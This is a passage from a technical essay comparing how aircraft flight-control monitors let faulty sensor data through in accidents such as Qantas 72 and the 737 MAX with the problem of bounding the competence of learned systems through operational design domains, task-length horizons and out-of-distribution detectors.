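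At 99 knots sensor 3 set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser to full nose-up, and the thrust pushed the nose up further. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged. The flight control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to direct law about ten seconds after the stall warning, for a reason unrelated to the frozen sensors. Direct law has no automatic trim. The crew did not realise they now had to trim by hand, and nobody responded to the message telling them to. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

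One check had detected the problem by comparing two values for the aircraft's weight. One set of computers on the A320 estimates the weight from the angle of attack, while the flight management system calculates it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. With two sensors frozen, the two values diverged, and a message on the flight management display asked the crew to check the gross weight. The crew missed the message, and even if they had seen it, they would have had to work out from a query about weight that the stall protection was not working.

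The investigators recommended a study of the warnings that crews get when the control law changes, and better training for recovery from an approaching stall. Neither measure would stop two frozen sensors from outvoting a third, which happened again in November 2014 on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) describes the flight.

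This time the frozen readings were too high rather than too low. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at angles that gave a combined value of about 4.5 degrees. Stall protection starts at a lower angle as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound, and as the A321 accelerated, that angle fell to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost nearly 4,000 feet, and the commander had to keep pulling the stick more than halfway back to hold the aircraft level.

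A minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the air data from unit 3, the only one with a correct angle of attack. The aircraft's fault display also flagged sensor 3. Technicians on the ground messaged the crew to suggest switching off unit 3 if necessary. The crew tried this, but nothing changed. After looking at the three readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, which left the computers with too few accepted sources for normal law, so the aircraft dropped to alternate law and lost its stall protection. The A321 then flew normally to its destination. The manufacturer examined the three sensors and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage.

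A month later, Airbus and the European regulator turned this improvisation into an emergency procedure for the A320 family, with a similar one for the A330 and A340. Pilots who see the same symptoms switch off two of the three air data units, which forces the reversion that the computers failed to make automatically.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 August 2005, north-west of Perth, a Boeing 777 operating Malaysia Airlines flight 124 pitched up without a command. The crew had problems with the airspeed indications, and the stall warning went off. According to the ATSB's summary in its Qantas report, two accelerometers in the aircraft's air data inertial unit had failed, and a design flaw in the unit's software let it treat data from one of them as valid. The 777 has a single such unit with redundant components inside it, while the A330 has three separate units.

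The spare accelerometers were of limited use because the program that chose among them was defective. Comparing the 777's three flight computers with one another could not reveal the error if all three received the same wrong acceleration.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. Two crashes, of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. On the Ethiopian flight, the emergency began directly after take-off, when the left sensor failed and sent erroneous data, according to *The BEA Weighs In*, a post on the blog Fear of Landing about the French bureau's comments on the Ethiopian report. The bureau also objected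 that the report included too little about the crew's performance before MCAS first activated, so it did not regard the sensor as the whole explanation.

Comparing the two sensors could not have shown which was right, but a disagreement was reason enough to switch MCAS off, because a 737 can fly without it. Boeing's redesign switches MCAS off when the sensors disagree, following the same logic as an Airbus command and monitor pair.

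### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is leading the inquiry. According to its preliminary account, reproduced by the independent research site NTSB Reports (2025), the plane lost only about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants still suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

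Four weeks later Airbus ordered airlines to change software on a large part of the A320 fleet before the next routine flight. Airbus said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) reports. Industry sources expected disruption to half the global fleet. The European and US regulators immediately made the change compulsory. On about two thirds of the affected aircraft, airlines had to restore an earlier version of the software, which took around two hours. Hundreds of others might also need new hardware, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report. Thales, which makes the elevator and aileron computer, insists in the same report that the computer meets Airbus's specifications and that the software is not its responsibility.

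Radiation can change the data stored in an integrated circuit when a high-energy particle strikes it. The ATSB considered whether this triggered the Qantas failure and had too little evidence to decide, but it called such strikes a continuing risk to airborne equipment.

The NTSB's preliminary text is more cautious than Airbus's statement. It does not mention radiation, and instead cites a concern, identified by Airbus, with the design of the computer's software as a "possible contributing factor". The two accounts are compatible, since a particle may corrupt a stored value, and whether that value reaches the elevators depends on the software that should catch it. The return to an earlier software version does not reduce the radiation, so if it is an adequate remedy, the earlier version presumably handles corrupted data better than the newer one did.

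Nobody has yet explained publicly which monitor should have caught the error, or why it did not. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, based on the first notification from the United States, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably happened while control was switching from one elevator and aileron computer to another. A monitor may have detected the fault and triggered the switch too late to prevent the upset, or the switch itself may have caused the movement. The airline replaced the second of the two computers and returned the aircraft to service, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). As of late August 2026, the NTSB still listed its investigation as ongoing.

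### Four ways past a monitor

The cases fall into four kinds, each with a different remedy. Air France 447, the A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, fits none of them because its computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed.

| Kind | Cases | Why the data got through | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data timed to pass the filter | Qantas 72 | Each spike ended before the rejection time, and one coincided with an unchecked sample | A monitor that looks for repeated deviations |
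| Bad data in agreement | XL Airways 888T, the 2014 A321 | Two wrong sensors outvoted a correct one | Evidence from a different kind of source |
| No comparison | 737 MAX | MCAS used one sensor at a time | A second sensor and a rule for disagreement |
| Corruption inside the computer | JetBlue 1230, if Airbus is right | Not yet explained | Probably software that checks its own stored data, or an independent computer |

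Some of the cases overlap. The Qantas spikes also began as corruption inside a computer, the air data unit, and then passed the flight computers' filter because of their timing. Malaysia 124 doesn't fit the table well, because its accelerometers had failed in the ordinary way and the defect was in the software that should have excluded their data.

Agreement among faulty sensors is the hardest of the four problems to fix by adjusting an existing monitor. A lower threshold or a shorter timer would only have made the A321 reject its good sensor sooner. A check for readings that never change might have worked, since two of the three sensors did not move for an hour and a half, but it would have to allow for how steady a healthy sensor can be in smooth cruise. The weight calculation on flight 888T checked the sensors against the take-off weight and the fuel burned, which ice in a sensor could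 not affect, so it did not depend on a vote among the sensors.

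## Can a learned system's competence be bounded like a flight envelope?

The monitors described so far check whether a measurement is right. Flight computers also use the measurements they accept to check whether the aircraft is still inside its flight envelope. A similar check for a learned system would need a boundary that engineers can write down and a computer can test in service.

### Why a flight envelope works

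Part of an aircraft's envelope follows from a simple formula. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of airspeed, and a wing gives its greatest lift just before it stalls. If an aircraft stalls at speed *V*₁ in steady level flight, then at load factor *n* it stalls at about

*V*ₙ = *V*₁√*n*.

In a level turn, the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 60 degrees of bank, the load factor is 2, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at about 170 knots in the turn. The load factor reaches 2.5, the usual structural limit for an airliner, at 66 degrees, close to the A330's bank limit of 67 degrees.

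The computers need only a few quantities to apply such limits, all of which they measure or calculate in flight. Test pilots don't have to fly every combination of weight, height and speed, because the formula covers the points between those they measure. Certification rules also add margins. An airliner's structure must carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and its approach speed must be at least 1.23 times the stall speed. Since 1.23 squared is about 1.5, the wing can carry about 1.5 times the aircraft's weight at that speed before it stalls.

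A learned system has a competence envelope, the set of situations in which it performs acceptably, but this envelope is very hard to specify for a system that works from camera images. A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels holds about 3.7 million numbers, and no known formula connects them to whether a network will detect a pedestrian. There is also no dependable safety margin, because an attacker can make a network fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice.

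### ODD, training data and model scope

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions for which engineers design a system. The idea comes from the car industry, where SAE International's driving automation standard, J3016, defines it. A typical ODD might cover motorways in daylight and dry weather. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition that EASA has adopted for aviation. That definition includes the "range and distribution" of each operating parameter and lets the limits on one parameter depend on another. For example, a camera system might be limited to 50 metres in bright light and 30 metres at dusk.

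These conditions describe the world around the system, but a network receives only data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) therefore characterises the ODD through the data, with categories such as nominal data, outliers and edge cases.

The training distribution is the source of the training examples. Engineers usually collect examples to represent the ODD, but the training distribution seldom matches the ODD exactly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a finished model often gets even some of its training examples wrong.

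*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin, Delmas and colleagues, 2023) argues that, rather than unfamiliar inputs, a monitor should look for inputs that the particular model gets wrong. These lie outside the model scope, which is the set of inputs *x* for which the model's answer *f*(*x*) equals the correct answer Ω(*x*). In the paper's experiments, very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those results failed to identify the one best at catching errors.

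The model scope is the closest of the three boundaries to the competence envelope, but no computer can test directly whether an input falls inside it. The test would require the correct answer, which would make the model unnecessary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls the definition "purely theoretical" for this reason. A monitor can only estimate whether an input is in scope.

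The model scope also depends on how accurate an answer has to be, so a stricter tolerance shrinks it even if the model stays the same. Researchers usually score a detector by dividing the area where its box overlaps the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to one side scores 0.67, which counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but wrong at the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues use for landing.

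An input can fall inside some of the three boundaries and outside others, in most combinations. The illustrative examples below concern a runway-detection network whose ODD is limited to clear daylight and the last 3 nautical miles of the approach.

| Image | In the ODD? | Like the training data? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runway in clear daylight, found correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
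| Similar runway, but the network marks a taxiway instead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runway in red desert, absent from training, found correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Runway in thin fog, absent from training, found correctly | No | No | Yes |
| Runway 4 miles away, common in training, found correctly | No | Yes | Yes |

An ODD monitor would accept the second image, the only dangerous one, and reject the last two, although the network handles both.

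### The landing cone

Dario and colleagues built monitors for a real version of this task, in which a network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD had four conditions. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be in the right position for exactly one runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. Six parameters define the generic landing approach cone, the paper's term for the right position and attitude.

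| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

This looks much like a flight envelope. Satellite navigation can supply the position and inertial sensors the attitude, so a few simple rules can check all six parameters without using the network. Engineers can verify these rules by ordinary means, which they can't do with the network.

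The team used a public collection of synthetic landing images, but only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) lay inside the cone. The team removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the network would have learned from thousands of images that its own ODD monitor would reject.

The images inside the cone also cover it thinly. Stefani (2026) writes that EASA's guidelines require applicants to demonstrate the "completeness" of the ODD. Dividing each of the six ranges into ten steps gives a million combinations, and 7,868 images can fill at most 0.8% of them, even ignoring differences between runways. An applicant could argue that neighbouring combinations look alike. For a stall speed, the formula justifies interpolating between tested points, but for a network the applicant would have to show that nothing unexpected happens between them.

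The monitor could not check the weather, because the data that came with each image gave the airport, runway, position, attitude and estimated time of day, but nothing about weather or lighting. An aircraft on a perfect approach in fog would have passed. When the team added its heaviest simulated fog to the 2,212 test images, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 29%. Strong image noise raised it to 82%. Neither change altered any of the six parameters. The network was still right on about 71% of the foggy images, even though the ODD excludes such weather, so the ODD and the model scope can differ widely.

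Even the conditions the monitor could check were a poor guide to errors. The published figures imply that, without added fog or noise, the network erred on about 22% of the test images outside the cone and about 20% of those inside. Chance could explain a gap that small. Most of the errors evidently had causes other than the aircraft's position or attitude. Even with two more monitors, the system caught only about half of the errors and raised many false alarms.

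### DLR's flight tests

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a monitor in flight and got a very different result. They used a six-rotor drone as a stand-in for an air taxi, with a network to detect people on the landing pad. EASA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component from the operational domain of the whole system, and the team set narrower limits for the network than for the aircraft.

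| Quantity | Limits for the aircraft | Limits for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

Each limit has a physical reason. People occupy fewer pixels from higher up, speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes how a person's shape appears. A geofence, a virtual boundary on the map, also kept the drone over the airfield, where the background was fairly uniform. But the team set the numbers using the available training data and engineering judgement, without a formula or a measured point of failure.

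In October 2022 the drone made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. On six of them, the planned height, speed or camera angle was outside the network's limits. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were real mannequins, and it found 51% of the mannequins present. Within the ODD, the figures were 96% and 87%. The overall figures include the results from within the ODD, so performance outside it must have been even worse.

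The ODD was a useful boundary, probably because some flights went far beyond it. The drone flew at 80 metres when the limit was 50, and the team tilted the camera by 45 degrees when the limit was 10. The comparison doesn't show whether performance drops sharply above 50 metres or would be almost as good at 60. The network also missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, so staying within it doesn't ensure safety. For an air taxi, missing a person is the more dangerous error because the aircraft could land on them.

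For the last flight, the team put three layers of adhesive tape over the lens. The planned height, speed and camera angle were within limits, but the images were badly blurred. A separate check on how much edge detail was visible could distinguish them from normal images.

An ODD monitor also depends on its own sensors. DLR's monitor estimates height above ground by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the navigation system's altitude. If that altitude is wrong but passes as valid, the monitor could accept images from well outside the limits. During these tests, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot and sent its results to an operator on the ground.

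### Mapping the boundary in a simulator

Engineers can also look for the boundary by experiment, much as test pilots do. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies this approach to a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centre line. A program runs the system in a flight simulator and builds a statistical model of where it behaves safely. The program then selects the next test likely to add the most information, which can mean one close to a suspected safety boundary. Each run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of conditions would be impractical.

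In a comparison of two networks trained for the same job, one had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line. The other did better there but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. An onboard monitor can use a map of these errors to switch to the better network for the current conditions, or to a verified fallback if neither is good enough.

This sets limits in a more principled way than judgement alone, but the map covers only the conditions the engineers chose to vary. If a network fails because of a shadow that the simulator never draws, the map will not show that failure. In service, the monitor also has to work from the system's own signals, which do not include the true position.

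### Task length as a boundary for agents

A language-model agent, which carries out a task over many steps, has no height or camera angle to limit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses task length as its main variable, measured by the time skilled people need. It estimates this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

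On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since followed with stronger models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. If the curve has the usual logistic shape, these two points determine the rest of it. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes,

odds of success = (289/*t*)^0.585,

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

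| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 33% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |

Only the 50% and 80% rows are METR's figures. The others are extrapolations, and the true success rate on very short tasks could be quite different. Still, the curve has no sharp drop comparable to a stall. An agent working at a tenth of its 50% horizon fails about one task in five, while an aircraft flying well above its stall speed hardly ever stalls. The designer therefore has to set the limit by choosing an acceptable failure rate.

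Task length is also only a proxy for difficulty. A task that takes a person five hours may be mostly routine typing, which a model can do quickly, while a ten-minute task may depend on a fact the model doesn't have. The horizon averages over such differences, so it can't show which five-hour tasks will fail. It also depends on the task set. METR's tasks need clear criteria for success, and a model may do worse on work with vague instructions or other people involved. In ordinary use, nobody has timed a person on the task, so the operator has to guess its length. A length limit can keep an agent away from work it will probably fail, but it can't detect that the agent is failing now.

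### What aviation guidance requires

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) covers all three boundaries. According to Torens and colleagues, applicants should define the parameters of the ODD, and their requirements should include ODD monitoring and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits, in both range and distribution. It should also monitor whether its outputs stay within set limits on performance and confidence, which comes closer to checking the model scope. If operating conditions become unsafe, the system should alert the user in time to act.

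The guidance gives less help with choosing the limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining the ODD and linking it to the assumptions about the whole system as a key remaining challenge for developers who follow the guidance.

None of this is yet a binding rule. EASA (2026) lists a formal proposal for specifications on trustworthy AI, dated November 2025, and a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated June 2026. Comments on the formal proposal closed in March, but EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present, and comments on it closed in August.

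The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. They had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), concentrates on how to develop and verify a model and mentions no requirement to monitor the ODD in service. It describes a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which fits poorly with competence that varies from one input to the next.

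The draft limits this risk by covering only models that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to assurance level C. That level normally applies when a failure would have "major" effects, and more severe effects call for level B or A. The Australian investigators classed the Qantas 72 upset as "hazardous", one step above major, so a learned function that could cause a similar upset would normally fall outside the standard.

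## Can a detector tell that an input is unlike the training data?

The monitor in the runway study would have accepted a perfect approach in fog, because none of its six parameters described the weather. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works on the image itself, so in principle it could flag fog, or an object that nobody thought to list. It needs a measure of how unfamiliar the image is, and most proposed measures are derived from the trained network itself.

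### Familiar things that look different, and new things

Under covariate shift, the same things look different, as when a network trained on daytime images has to work at night. The distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that *y* is the correct label for input *x*, stays the same. The causes Hodge and colleagues list include blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and a program that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

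Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes the network was not trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane shown to a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog". Either answer would be wrong. The same network may well recognise a cat at night, in which case an alarm would only make the system less available.

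The terms are not settled. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) call a new class a "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known classes with unusual attributes, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images were taken in summer. This section uses "semantic shift" to mean the appearance of new classes.

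Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, if doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, some readings that used to count as normal now count as high. A detector that examines only the inputs cannot detect this change.

### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

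*pᵢ* = exp(*fᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*).

The simplest OOD score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability. If it is low, the detector raises an alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence but still useful for ranking inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but the score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher. The score did much worse on text close to the training data. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC for spotting words from blogs was 0.61.

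Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits before softmax normalises them. In its simplest form, the energy of an input is

*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*),

and a higher energy counts as more suspect. Two inputs with different logits show how this differs from softmax.

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
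| 10, 8, 7 | 0.84 | −10.17 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | −3.17 |

The second set of logits is the first with 7 subtracted from each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are identical. The energy also depends on the logits' overall level, so it rises by 7. The logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding the largest logit cancels the effect of the overall level, so the result is −0.17 for both inputs.

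That level can be informative. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one have similar top probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11). They argue that energy tracks how common an input is, because training tends to lower the energy of the training examples. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise treats energy as a substitute for −log *p*(*x*), up to a constant that is the same for every input. If this were exact, the second input in the table would be about 1,100 (e⁷) times less probable than the first.

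But the logits of an ordinary classifier don't have to match the density of real images. For an example whose correct class is *y*, the usual training loss is

−*f*ᵧ + log Σⱼ exp(*fⱼ*).

Adding 7 to every logit lowers the first term of the loss by 7 and raises the second by 7, so both inputs in the table have the same loss. Training therefore doesn't directly reward a high overall logit level on familiar inputs, even if one often develops. A faint or partly hidden example of a familiar class might also produce low logits, so the second input's higher energy is a reason to suspect that it is unfamiliar, but not proof.

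In their main test, Liu and colleagues gave images from six other datasets to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the softmax score accepted 51% of the other images on average, and the energy score accepted 33%. Average AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, was only slightly higher with energy (0.919) than with softmax (0.909), and energy had the lower AUROC on two of the six datasets. Energy seems to be the better score near that threshold, but its advantage is much less clear across all thresholds.

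Further training can widen the gap between the energies of familiar and foreign images. The team trained the network on a large, varied collection of foreign images as well, penalising low energies on these and high energies on familiar ones. The share of foreign images accepted as familiar fell to about 3%. This method requires suitable foreign images for training. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates OOD methods on plant diseases, also uses foreign validation images to decide how high the energy of foreign images should be.

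### Distances and reconstruction errors

Other detectors look one step earlier in the network, at its features, the numbers that feed the final classification layer. If *z* is the feature vector of a new input, the Mahalanobis method computes

(*z* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *m*)

for the average feature vector *m* of each class and keeps the smallest result. The matrix *S* describes how the features vary within classes, so the distance counts a deviation for less in directions where familiar examples already vary widely. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, has 10. A point 3 units from the class average along the first feature scores 9, while a point 10 units away along the second scores only 1.

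The method assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud, which can be wrong. If the training images show trucks only from the front or the side, their features may form two separate clusters. An input halfway between them could match the class average exactly and score 0, although no training example is near it. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance from *z* to the closest stored training example, or to the *k*-th closest so that one odd example matters less. However, it requires storing and searching many feature vectors.

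Reconstruction detectors compress the input *x*, rebuild it as *x̂* and score the difference, usually as the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². A network trained to compress and rebuild faces should rebuild a bicycle badly. However, it may rebuild a blank wall almost perfectly, because plain images are easy to compress even if the training data contained none. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a reconstruction component to their classifiers, and the resulting detector beat the softmax score on some tasks but not all.

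### Why a density model can prefer foreign images

The most direct approach is to model *p*(*x*) itself and reject inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

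| Model trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data. Summed over the 3,072 numbers in each image, the gap between the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 test set is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number gets a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

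Glow transforms an image *x* into a simpler set of numbers *z* and calculates

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*z*) + log |∂*z*/∂*x*|.

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around the image. The first term was somewhat lower for house numbers, mostly as hoped. The volume term was much higher for them and outweighed the first, so it looked like the cause of the anomaly. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but the anomaly persisted. For models of this type, they trace the gap to the location and variances of the two data sets and the curvature of the model's density.

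A simpler case shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a familiar image follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0, but nearly all familiar images lie about √3072, or 55, units away. Foreign images with the same mean and half the variance lie only about 39 units from the centre, so they have a higher density than almost any familiar image, by about 1,100 bits on average. A detector that rejects only low densities will accept them all.

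One remedy is to reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. This typicality test would separate the two groups in this example almost perfectly. It would fail on foreign images in which half the numbers had variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, because those images are also about 55 units from the centre. Li and colleagues object that typicality has several definitions, which can lead to very different detectors, and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

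They also have a more basic objection. If a share *π* of all inputs is foreign, the probability that a given input is foreign is

*π* *p*(*x*|foreign) / [*π* *p*(*x*|foreign) + (1 − *π*) *p*(*x*|familiar)].

A density model supplies only *p*(*x*|familiar). Without the density of foreign inputs, even a perfect model of the familiar ones can't give the answer.

In one of their examples, familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign data one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the familiar data is the same at −2 and 2, so a detector based on it gives both the same score, although −2 almost certainly comes from the familiar group. This detector's AUROC is about 0.86. A score that rises with *x* reaches 0.92, the best possible, but choosing it requires knowing that foreign data tend to have higher values.

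Density also depends on the scale used to record the data. If a quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere, but the density of its square is highest near 0. Storing pixel brightness on a different scale can therefore change which images have the lowest density, and so which ones the detector rejects. Changing the scale doesn't affect the ratio of the foreign density to the familiar one.

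### What a learner can do without foreign examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether a learner can do without this information in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper. They call OOD detection learnable if one algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. It must do so for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions in a given set, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

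If the set contains all possible pairs of familiar and foreign distributions, detection isn't learnable. Some inputs may come from either distribution, and the best decision about them depends on how often each distribution produces them, which can't be determined from familiar examples alone. Forbidding overlap does not generally solve the problem. If the training examples include the values 1.2 and 1.4, a new value of 1.3 could be an ordinary case missing from the examples or belong to a foreign distribution that fills the gap.

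For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance. The researchers also show, more usefully, that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that no single detector will work everywhere.

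Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this too pessimistic. Under the definition above, engineers must be able to fix in advance how many examples any desired accuracy requires. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker version, in which the algorithm keeps collecting examples until it has enough, with no limit known beforehand. Lack of overlap is still not enough under the weaker version, a negative result that disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. With a further assumption, several of the negative results become positive.

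| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable without a fixed limit? | Learnable with a fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known width between familiar and foreign inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| A density that changes smoothly, for either group | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| A familiar region with no holes or dents, and a continuous density | Yes | No |

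Their algorithm for the second row accepts an input only if no foreign distribution consistent with the assumptions could have produced it. When the gap is known to be wider than *τ*, it accepts everything within *τ* of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with a threshold of *τ*. It never accepts a foreign input. It rejects many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as training examples fill the familiar region.

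The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taking ten steps along each of the landing cone's six parameters gave a million combinations, and doing the same for 3,072 pixel values would give 10³⁰⁷². Practical detectors avoid this by measuring distance between features, which are far fewer. The guarantee then requires a gap between familiar and foreign features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that current methods may do well because the data in common tests happen to have such convenient properties.

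### Whether the gap exists in practice

Li and colleagues show that a network's features can lack the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, since that never helped it separate its own three classes. They think common detectors measure the wrong thing in this sense. Feature methods measure whether an input produces unusual features, and softmax methods measure whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to assign, but an input from a new class may produce ordinary features and a confident label.

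To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, the team trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and foreign features, which a real detector would not have. The familiar images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the hardest foreign set contained similar photographs of other things. Results improved slowly as the networks got larger. The largest was a version of DINOv2, an encoder (a network that turns images into features) trained on internet-scale data. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse.

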